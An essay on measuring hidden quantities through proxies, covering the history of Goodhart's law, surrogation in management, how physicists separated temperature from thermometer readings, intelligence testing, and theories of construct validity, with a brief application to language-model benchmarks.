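# Measuring a hidden quantity by its proxies: Goodhart's law, construct validity and AI capability

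## Hidden quantities, proxies and Goodhart's law

A latent quantity is one that people cannot observe directly and must infer from its effects on things they can observe. Intelligence and the capability of an AI system are examples, as was temperature for the early makers of thermometers, who had readings long before they had a theory of heat. To put a number on a latent quantity, people measure an observable proxy and assume that it rises and falls with the quantity. That assumption can fail, particularly once somebody starts to reward, select or train on the proxy. The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's remark in 1975 about money and inflation. Construct validity, a related concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what the tester wants to measure.

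A person's knowledge of French can't be measured directly, so a teacher might test them on 50 French words and count how many they can translate. Knowledge of French is then the latent quantity, and the count is the proxy. The construct is the concept the teacher means the test to measure. The teacher has to define it before anyone can judge the test, since "knowledge of French" may or may not include pronunciation or the ability to follow a conversation. The count works as a proxy because the things that build vocabulary, such as lessons, reading and time in France, tend to build other French skills too. Someone who knows 45 of the words will usually follow a French film better than someone who knows 15.

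The conclusions we can draw from the score depend on its scale. On an ordinal scale, 30 means more French than 20, but we can't tell how much more. On an interval scale, equal differences in the score stand for equal differences in the quantity, so the step from 10 to 20 would represent as much French as the step from 40 to 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 40 would mean twice as much French as 20. The score is on a ratio scale as a count of words, because 40 words are twice 20, but it is ordinal at best as a measure of French. If the list runs from *pain* to rare literary words, a beginner may gain the first ten points in an afternoon, while an advanced reader may need years for the last ten. Someone who scores zero may still know some French. Even the order can be wrong, as when a cook who has worked in Lyon for years scores below a student who has read Racine but cannot hold a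 simple conversation.

### Goodhart's remark of 1975

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many adopted monetary targets as an intermediate step. They chose a monetary aggregate, a defined total of cash and bank deposits, and tried to steer its growth. They based the choice on economists' estimates of demand-for-money equations, which relate the money that people and firms hold to incomes and interest rates. If such an equation had held steady in the past, a central bank that controlled money could hope to control nominal incomes, and through them prices.

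Charles Goodhart worked for many years as an economist at the Bank of England. His first-person note *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, recalls that each country tended to target the monetary aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. He allowed that the oil shock and the sharp swings in interest rates of 1973–74 would explain some of the decline, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed the law that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He intended it as a joke, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

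Commentators usually have the British case in mind. In May 1971 the Bank of England published a consultative document that abandoned direct controls on bank lending in favour of interest rates and open market operations, as Goodhart recalled in *Competition and credit control* (2015). The Bank's economists had some reason for confidence, because an earlier study by L. D. Price had concluded that demand-for-money equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974), a Bank paper, quotes that conclusion and re-examines it in the light of later events. Goodhart later remarked, in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (1992), that economists had rarely claimed such good properties for so many equations only to watch them collapse.

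Accounts differ on which monetary aggregate the law was about. Dan Davies's essay *goodhart as epistemologist* names M0, the narrowest British measure, which consists mostly of notes and coin. The evidence points instead to M3, a broad measure that includes bank deposits. *Lawgiver returns* (1986), a Spectator notice of Goodhart's return to the City, gives sterling M3 as the prime example, and Goodhart named the same aggregate in 1992 when he described how the Treasury lost faith in monetary targets. But according to *The 1981 Budget*, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced the British M3 target only in July 1976, the year after Goodhart's Sydney paper. Goodhart recalled Britain as one of the countries with targets by 1975, so he either had something less formal in mind or confused two periods. The safest reading is that he was describing a pattern across several countries, and that sterling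 M3 became the standard example afterwards.

In 1980 the Thatcher government set multi-year targets for the money supply. Within months it cut interest rates, although the targeted aggregate was still overshooting its range, because ministers had accepted that policy was already tight enough. The aggregate, a proxy for how tight policy was, indicated loose money while parts of British industry were close to collapse.

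Under Goodhart's law, a correlation can be real and still fail when someone tries to use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on customs that held while nobody was trying to use it. Steele quotes Goodhart making the same point about money, that past relationships depended on the policy the authorities were then pursuing and nothing guaranteed they would survive a change of policy.

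The economist Robert Lucas made a closely related argument, the Lucas critique, and gave it a theoretical basis that Goodhart's quip lacked. People adjust their behaviour to policy, so a model fitted under one policy cannot predict the results of another unless it includes their reactions. Goodhart has noted that his own version is somewhat wider, because it also covers the authorities who set a target. They want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

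### From a "regularity" to a "measure"

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, and he may well have been first, since versions of his law go back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In 1976 he gave the example of school achievement tests, which may indicate achievement well under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators. Teaching itself also suffers, an effect that Goodhart's sentence does not cover.

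The wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law came two decades after Goodhart's Sydney paper. *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it more neatly in *Audit in the British University system* (1997) as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording suited her subject, because examinations were meant from the start to raise standards as well as measure them. Her paper recalls that the nineteenth-century Cambridge syndicate for school examinations introduced written papers for that purpose.

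The rewording changed the claim. Goodhart described a regularity, which is a relation between two things, in his case money and nominal incomes. Strathern mentioned only a measure, not what it measures. She also wrote that the measure ceases to be good, without the qualification in Goodhart's "will tend to collapse". And Goodhart's central bank was trying to influence inflation by controlling money, whereas "target" covers any number that anyone hopes to reach, including the inflation rate itself. This drift began before Hoskin and Strathern. The Spectator's 1986 notice already described a statistic that gives true readings when used for observation and false ones when used for control. Its writer joked that sterling M3 would doubtless become reliable, since the Chancellor had just set a target for it that nobody would heed.

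### Does the law apply to direct measures?

Davies thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law cannot be right. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A campaign to eliminate smallpox can aim for zero cases, and the number of cases will still be a good measure of its progress. Davies points out in a later essay, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have objected to targets in general.

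Davies reads Goodhart's law as applying to policy based on proxies for a complex system's internal states, which nobody can observe directly. On his reading, it doesn't apply to measures of inputs and outputs. These may be inaccurate, but they measure what the manager cares about, so they don't depend on a statistical regularity that could collapse. He advises managers to target what they care about directly. When people complain about teaching to the test, he would rather say they have failed to test for the outcomes they want.

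The best reply is in a reader's comment on the later essay. The reader points out that health officials can't count smallpox cases directly, only the cases that are detected or reported. An official can lower the number of detected cases by testing less, and the number of reported cases by threatening people who file reports. The reader adds that the consumer price index is also an indirect measure of inflation, and that it would be unwise to let the central bank compile the index used to judge it.

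The reply seems right, and it also applies to the thermostat. A thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor, so if the sensor is beside a radiator, it can read 20 degrees while the far end of the room stays cold. Davies's distinction between outputs and proxies is therefore one of degree. It is still useful, because an outsider who doubts the smallpox figures can go into the villages and look for patients, while one who doubts a pupil's French score can only set another task and infer their ability from the result.

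The monetary case is also not the cleanest example of what Davies describes, because central banks had figures for the things they cared about, incomes and prices. They targeted money because it looked manageable, and when that failed, many of them could follow Davies's advice and target inflation instead. No one can target knowledge of French directly, because every test of it is another proxy. Another reader of Davies raised this difficulty about schooling in general, saying that no test can measure some of the things people want education to accomplish.

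### Mistaking the proxy for the quantity

People use the name "Goodhart's law" for two different mistakes. One is to keep relying on a proxy after pressure has broken its link to the hidden quantity, as central banks did with money. The other is to treat the proxy as the quantity itself, which can happen without any pressure. A parent makes this second mistake if they see 38 out of 50 on a school report and conclude that 38 is how much French the child knows, even if the test is honest and the score is a fair indication.

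Philosophers use the word reification for the general habit of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. Alfred North Whitehead called it the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in 1925. Accounting researchers study a narrower form by experiment. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the word surrogation for what managers do when they forget that a measure only represents a strategic aim and act as though the measure were the aim. For instance, a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction may come to treat the survey score as customer satisfaction.

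Choi and colleagues expected pay to affect surrogation, and in two experiments they compared paying managers on a single measure of a strategic aim with paying them on several measures of the same aim. Surrogation was more common with the single measure. They favour an explanation from the psychology of judgement called attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a question about something hard to grasp answers an easier question about something close at hand without noticing the switch. Seeing several measures makes it harder to believe that any one of them is the aim itself.

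Bonuses alone do not explain the managers' behaviour, because the tendency persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive and when they changed it so that favouring the measure cost the participants money. *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* reports that the presence of a measure is enough to produce the effect, even with no pay attached. It also supports the theory that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping measure and aim apart. In a brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases naming measures than to phrases naming strategies. This fits the idea that a measure takes less effort to hold in mind, though a difference in activation cannot show that anyone has confused the two.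 *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports a partial remedy, finding less surrogation among managers who had helped to select the strategy.

### How surrogation hides a broken proxy

Suppose the French teacher, under pressure to show results, hands out the 50 words a week before the test, and the class average rises from 25 to 48. This is one of several ways pressure can make a proxy unreliable. A head teacher who treats the score as a proxy can check whether the pupils' French has improved by anything like as much, by testing them on 50 new words or talking to them. If the head teacher instead believes the score is the pupils' French, there is nothing to check, and any pupils who score well but can't hold a conversation would only show that conversation is a poor test of French. Some scientists have held a version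 of this second view on principle, called operationalism, which defines a concept by the procedure that measures it.

Wells Fargo, an American bank, had a strategy of building long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked progress by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued in 2019 that the metric had replaced the strategy. Employees opened accounts that customers had never asked for, and each sham account raised the cross-selling figures without reflecting a closer relationship.

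Pressure to raise a measure can also increase people's trust in it, when it should reduce that trust. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that people whose pay depended on a single measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe it tracked the real outcome better, possibly to make their beliefs consistent with their actions. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the people who work most closely with a distorted measure may be the slowest to doubt it.

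Central bankers in the 1970s had separate figures for the money stock, incomes and prices. They never mistook money for inflation, and anyone with a chart could see when the figures stopped moving together. The French teacher has only test scores. To find a gap between the scores and the students' French, the teacher needs other evidence of how well they know French, and must first believe that this knowledge is distinct from the score.

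## How temperature was told apart from thermometer readings

Early thermometer makers, like the French teacher, had readings but no separate way to observe the quantity they were measuring. Yet by the second half of the nineteenth century, physicists could calculate an air thermometer's error to within hundredths of a degree. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traced this progress in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). It is the best-documented case of scientists separating a latent quantity from its proxies.

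Temperature measurement started from bodily sensation. People can feel that one thing is hotter than another, and fluids expand and contract roughly in step with those feelings. A tube of fluid without numbers, called a thermoscope, therefore gives an ordinal scale of hotness. But it also contradicts some of the sensations that made people trust it. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, will feel two different temperatures where the thermoscope shows one. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter although the thermoscope shows that they are warmer in summer. People trusted the thermoscope in such cases because it was more consistent than sensation and agreed with it most of the time.

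### Making a fixed point

To put numbers on a thermoscope, a maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand could endure, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book. Most makers settled on freezing and boiling water, but boiling water turned out to be a poor standard.

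*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that even the best thermometers in 1776 differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked water's boiling point. The Royal Society of London appointed a committee on the problem that year. Differences in air pressure explained part of the spread. Jean-André De Luc of Geneva, a committee member, had also found that water warmed by more than a degree between its first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air was making water bubble too early, so he spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The airless water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that the vessel also affected the boiling point, with water boiling at 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal.

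Henry Cavendish, another member of the committee, recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam instead, which worked well. Chang's pages for the University of Cambridge describe an 1842 experiment by François Marcet in which the steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it was above 105°C. But around 1880 John Aitken discovered that steam free of dust can cool below its usual point without condensing. The steam point had looked fixed because ordinary air is dusty. Chang concluded that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured", meaning that experimenters had to specify the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007), Chang asks schools to stop teaching that pure water always boils at 100°C.

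Experimenters could in principle do all this without a numerical scale. A thermoscope is enough to show that a point is steady, because the fluid only has to return to the same mark.

### The circle

Once a maker has two fixed points, the obvious next step is to mark them 0 and 100 and divide the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. This assumes that the fluid expands by the same amount for every degree. The NYU slides reproduce Chang's comparison of three fluids, in which each row gives the readings of three thermometers in the same conditions:

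| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way. Between those points, at most one of the fluids expands evenly, and perhaps none does.

We want to know a quantity X, here temperature. We can't observe X, so we observe Y, the height of the fluid in a thermometer. To get from Y to X we need a law, X = *f*(Y). But to discover or test *f* by experiment, we would need to know the values of X as well as those of Y. A second thermometer doesn't help, because it relies on an *f* of its own. Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

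One way to respond to disagreement between thermometers is to deny that there is a true temperature to find. An operationalist can say that mercury temperature and alcohol temperature are different quantities, and a conventionalist can pick one fluid as the standard. De Luc believed that there was a true temperature and tried to find it by mixing water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On De Luc's scale, with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, a mixture that should have been at 40.0 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 37.8 on one filled with olive oil, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. He concluded that mercury was the best fluid for thermometers.

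De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use until somebody had settled this. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while a rival theory implied that they were cooler. To decide between the theories by experiment, researchers would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

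### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He called this agreement comparability, and he could test for it without any theory of heat.

Mercury thermometers disagreed with one another because the glass expands along with the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354.0. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. When Regnault filled them with air at different densities, their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Not all other gases matched air, and a thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas differed from it by almost 3 degrees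 at around 320°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

A type of thermometer that fails this test cannot be accurate, provided that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang treats this condition as an assumption that neither logic nor experience can prove. A type that passes may still be wrong. If air expanded unevenly, every air thermometer would have the same error, and they would all agree. Likewise, each pupil can get the same score on two vocabulary tests built to the same plan, though neither measures conversation. If alcohol thermometers had also passed Regnault's test but still disagreed with air thermometers, the test could not have decided between them. Regnault had found the most consistent instrument available, but he had not shown that air expands evenly with temperature.

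### Thomson's absolute scale

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted that Regnault had solved the practical problem. But he called the air-thermometer scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on how one particular gas behaves. He wanted a definition that did not depend on any substance.

Thomson based his temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, published in 1824. Carnot compared an engine to a waterwheel, with heat doing work as it descends from a hot body to a cold one. He argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether steam or air drives the piston. Thomson saw that the work could therefore define the temperatures. On his scale, a unit of heat descending through one degree always yields the same work. On the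 air thermometer's scale, it yields less work at high temperatures than at low ones. When Thomson made the two scales agree at 0 and 100, a reading of 200 on the air thermometer corresponded to about 180 on his.

This definition did not last, because Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering an engine comes out again, like water from a wheel. James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine converts some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson gave a new definition, based on the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one temperature (Q₁) and gives out at another (Q₂):

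T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If the engine takes 400 units of heat from the boiler and releases 300 to the condenser, the boiler's absolute temperature is four-thirds of the condenser's, and the other 100 units have become work. The new scale has a true zero, so it is a ratio scale. It also agrees closely with the air thermometer's scale if one counts from the point where the pressure of air would fall to zero. Joule had suggested the form of the definition with this agreement in mind, so the air thermometer influenced the definition that physicists later used to correct its readings.

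Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson needed another way to measure absolute temperature. He and Joule showed that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give it exactly. To measure how far real gases depart from the ideal, they forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but air cools slightly, and they used the amount of cooling to calculate a correction. According to the NYU slides, the air thermometer read 0.04 degrees too high at 40 degrees above melting ice, and 0.41 degrees too low at 300.

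### Repeated correction

The correction still depended on readings from the thermometers that it was meant to correct. A version from 1887, associated with Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, shows why this did little harm. It describes a real gas by the equation

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the gas's small departure from the ideal. Joule and Thomson's results gave φ as 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³, with p₀ the standard pressure and T₀ the temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ we need T, which we don't yet know. So we put in the gas thermometer's own reading, calculate φ, recalibrate the thermometer and repeat. Suppose that the reading is wrong by one part in a thousand. The value of φ will then be wrong by about three parts in a thousand, but φ itself is only about 0.001, so the error in the corrected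 temperature is a few parts in a million.

Strictly, one has to show that successive corrections keep shrinking and that thermometers filled with different gases converge on the same values. Joule and Thomson made only one correction.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. To find the freezing point of mercury, Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later checked the same temperature range with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which works by electricity, and all gave a freezing point of around −40°C. This was better evidence than the agreement among Regnault's air thermometers, because instruments that rely on different physical effects are less likely to share an error.

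Chang thinks absolute temperature had no real values until somebody tied the abstract concept to physical operations, so physicists were not closing in on a value that already existed. Isaac disagrees. He points out that scientists cannot simply choose to make repeated measurements converge, because measurements converge only if the thing measured is stable. Methods that rest on very different theories, for example, agree on Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Isaac's argument is convincing on the existence of stable points such as the freezing point of mercury. He also holds that the distances between such points are independent of us, which is harder to accept because Thomson's two scales put different distances between the same points, and physicists did not choose between them by experiment alone.

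### Why the corrections converged

Thermometer makers were partly lucky that water normally contains dissolved air and air normally contains dust. Otherwise the boiling and steam points would have varied, and makers in different cities would have had no common reference points.

The rival instruments also nearly agreed from the start. Between 0 and 100°C, mercury and air thermometers hardly differed, and at 250°C the worst of Regnault's mercury thermometers was only 3 degrees away from the air thermometer. Repeated correction relies on a first reading that is already close, and physicists might not have had one if they had only had water and alcohol thermometers, which can differ by 18 degrees in the middle of the scale.

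The theory of heat engines mattered most, because it gave temperature a role outside thermometers. Temperature limits how much work an engine can get from its fuel, whether or not anyone measures it. Thomson's work let physicists say that an air thermometer was wrong and by how much, when previously they could say only that it disagreed with other thermometers.

### Intelligence tests

Intelligence testing began with a similar process of mutual correction, but people disagree about whether it ever escaped the circularity. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, thinks it mostly did not.

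In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a test to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. They had no accepted theory of intelligence, so they compared the scores with outside opinions such as teachers' assessments, changed the test where the two disagreed, and tried again. The teachers' opinions served as a check on the test, as bodily sensation had for the first thermoscopes.

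Lewis Terman, who produced the American version in 1916, defined IQ as a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100. He chose the questions so that the average child of each age would score 100. The scores were close to a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, largely because of the questions he had selected. By 1937 he and Maud Merrill recognised that they had to assume intelligence is normally distributed in order to construct equal units, but would have needed equal units to test that assumption. They compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". This is the problem of nomic measurement again, except that the assumption is about the population instead of a fluid.

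In 1919 Terman cited the agreement between different examiners as evidence that his test was valid. The evidence for the 1937 revision was its agreement with the original test. Both are forms of Regnault's comparability, which cannot show that an instrument measures the right thing.

David Wechsler, who published a rival test in 1939, saw the circularity. He objected that agreement with an older test is evidence only if the older test is valid, and that teachers' judgements are strange evidence for a test that Binet had designed to improve on them. He then used the same kinds of evidence for his own test. He did improve the scoring by measuring how far each person was from their age group's average. Under the old formula, a child two standard deviations below that average had an IQ of 76 at age six but 84 at fourteen. Wechsler defined intelligence as a kind of biological energy in 1941, but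 by 1958 he thought that energy was only a metaphor.

Akbay calls this history "degenerate bootstrapping" because definitions, tests and validation were revised to fit one another, with too little outside evidence to correct them. He doesn't count school grades as independent evidence, since exams and intelligence tests involve similar tasks. Defenders of the tests have long replied that the scores are useful for prediction. Akbay puts their correlation with job performance at around 0.2, so the scores account for about 4% of the variation in performance. This link to something outside school is real but weak, and a test can predict well without anyone knowing what it measures.

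Other defenders have turned to brain research. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed that differences in intelligence arise in a network linking the parietal and frontal regions. Early scans had shown less brain activity in high scorers as they solved reasoning puzzles, which suggested that their brains were more efficient. But a 2013 study found more activity in the relevant networks when the task was hard. Akbay thinks this research could end the circularity, but notes that researchers still judge a brain measure by how well it correlates with IQ.

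The comparison with thermometers is a little unfair to psychologists. Thermometer makers worked without a theory for some two centuries before Thomson, and Regnault's test didn't use one either. Akbay's evidence suggests that intelligence testers have got about as far as Regnault did, with instruments that agree fairly well and can rank people. But Joule and Thomson could calculate how far an air thermometer departed from absolute temperature, while psychologists have no comparable theory for working out which measure is wrong when a brain scan and an IQ test give conflicting results for the same person.

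## What a test score is supposed to measure

Psychologists had no theory that could correct their tests, but they still had to explain what a score meant. Researchers now face the same problem with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and often describe the results in words borrowed from psychology. Suppose a developer announces that a model can reason because it scored 90% on a reasoning test. The strength of this evidence depends on how the score relates to reasoning.

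In 1955, two psychologists proposed an account of how a test score relates to the quantity it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that language-model researchers should adopt this account. It competes with several later accounts and with an older view, operationalism, which holds that there is no relation to explain.

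### Operationalism

The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a scientific concept means no more than the operations scientists use to measure it. The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar claim in 1923, writing that intelligence is what the tests of intelligence test. He offered this as a narrow starting definition that later findings might widen.

On this view, intelligence is the test score, so the score can't be a poor proxy for it. When the French teacher hands out the 50 words in advance, an operationalist who defines "French" as the score has to accept that the pupils' French has improved, and has no grounds for calling the test misleading.

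Operationalism appeals to people who distrust talk of hidden traits. In 1950 the psychologist Anne Anastasi called it pure speculation to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, the outside result testers check it against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, objected that psychologists usually want to say more than an operational definition allows. A theorist who defines hunger as the time since an animal last ate will still want to allow for the energy it has used since. Physicists treat the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory as the same kind of quantity, though they cannot measure both the same way.

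People who use tests need to make predictions about new situations. A counsellor with a client's anxiety score may have to guess how the client will behave in a situation where nobody has tried the test. An operationalist can list what the score has predicted so far, and can assume that a new test predicts the same things if it predicts scores on the old one. Cronbach and Meehl replied that this assumption holds only if neither test reliably measures anything the other misses. Otherwise the tester must either treat every test as measuring a separate quantity or form a view about what the tests have in common.

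### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl served on a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before they release a test. Some tests were easy to validate. Testers who want to predict exam results can correlate the scores with those results, and testers who want to cover the 2,000 most common French words can check that the test samples those words fairly. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for cases where nobody accepts any single result or body of material as an adequate definition of the quality being measured.

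Cronbach and Meehl argued that to make clear what a construct such as anxiety is, we have to set out the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of such laws a nomological network. A law can connect two observable things, two constructs, or one of each, and it can be merely statistical. Some of the laws must involve observations, so that results can count against the theory. On this account, we will know exactly what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it, and until then the concept stays somewhat vague.

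"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an invented example in which scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret this correlation. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. The tester then looks for other correlations and finds that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. If the current theory of anxiety fits all these results, we can be fairly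 confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

One personality scale illustrates why a single criterion is not enough to define what a test measures. Psychologists developed it on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Researchers later found high scores among professional actors, high school dropouts and Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Nobody would define psychopathy by acting or hunting accidents, but Cronbach and Meehl thought that any clinician who knew the scale could have guessed these results, because clinicians had a rough theory of what it measured.

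The network can also provide rough estimates. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in creativity test scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory problems that require some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation.

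When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose which to revise, but required fresh data to check the revision. They warned that a test developer who always blames the theory is heading for delusion. Their own attitude to IQ shows how easily this can happen. They wrote that if three teachers complain that a child with an IQ of 135 is stupid, psychologists should trust the score and ask what has distorted the teachers' judgement. They compared this to thermometers replacing the sense of touch, though thermometers were supported by the theory of heat.

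Few psychologists have built such networks. By 1980 Cronbach himself was complaining that the typical validation report had become a pile of correlations with no argument to connect them. Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, for this reason, the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom makes the more basic objection that hardly any psychological term has a network specific enough to pick out one thing. If all we know about a trait is that it rises with three others, many different traits could fit that description. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded that an incomplete network leaves a construct's meaning vague, but they expected further research to make it more precise. They also accepted that validation persuades only people who share the network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness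 and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not.

### Validating an interpretation or a use

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never the test itself. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick made this idea central to his account of validity, and Michael Kane later developed it into the argument-based approach, in which testers judge whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. American educational researchers and psychologists followed this approach in their 2014 professional standards and rejected the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

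Kane asks the tester to set out the steps from a performance to a decision and to defend the assumption behind each one. If a school uses the French test to place pupils in classes, the tester has to show that the marking is accurate, that a different 50 words would give similar scores, that vocabulary correlates with the skills the classes require, and that pupils learn more when placed this way. The same test could pass all four checks and still be useless for choosing court interpreters. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used general intelligence tests to select staff for better jobs, because an employer's tests had to assess people's suitability for the job.

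This approach also works well when people change their behavior in response to a test. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard discussed a case in which medical school applicants take science courses instead of humanities to raise their admission-test scores, and the test becomes a worse predictor of who will succeed. If validity belongs to a use of the test, then the test was valid for selecting students and stopped being so, even though its questions stayed the same. That change would be hard to explain if validity belonged to the test alone.

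Messick included the social consequences of using a test in the assessment of its validity. Critics reply that this makes validity so broad that nobody can tell where a tester should establish it. Freiesleben adds that the approach offers little help in working out what is being measured, which matters most for abstract constructs such as reasoning. Kane largely agrees, saying that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. His account of how to get from a score to a decision is therefore less opposed than it looks to Cronbach and Meehl's account of how to give "reasoning" a meaning.

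### The causal account

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They thought both approaches had lost sight of this simple idea, and that even large correlations were not enough for validity.

*Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (Hood, 2008) describes a town without rulers, where a researcher estimates teenagers' heights from their weights and shoe sizes. The estimates may be quite good. But growth causes both height and shoe size, and height does not itself cause shoe size. On a strict reading of the causal account, shoe size therefore predicts height without being a valid measure of it. This distinction would matter if the school basketball team started selecting players by shoe size, since a player could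 buy bigger shoes without growing.

The account also describes clearly what goes wrong when the French teacher hands out the words. The teacher raises the pupils' scores without improving their French much. An operationalist can't say this, and a believer in networks can say it only indirectly, by noticing that the scores have stopped correlating with other things.

It is hard to show that the attribute exists and causes test scores. Hood argues that *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from the correlations between mental tests, describes differences between people and is not a cause inside any one of them. His reason is that the statistical models behind *g* contain no information about processes within a person. But he also argues that testing commits psychologists to treating abilities as real, whatever they say about it, and that this commitment does no harm.

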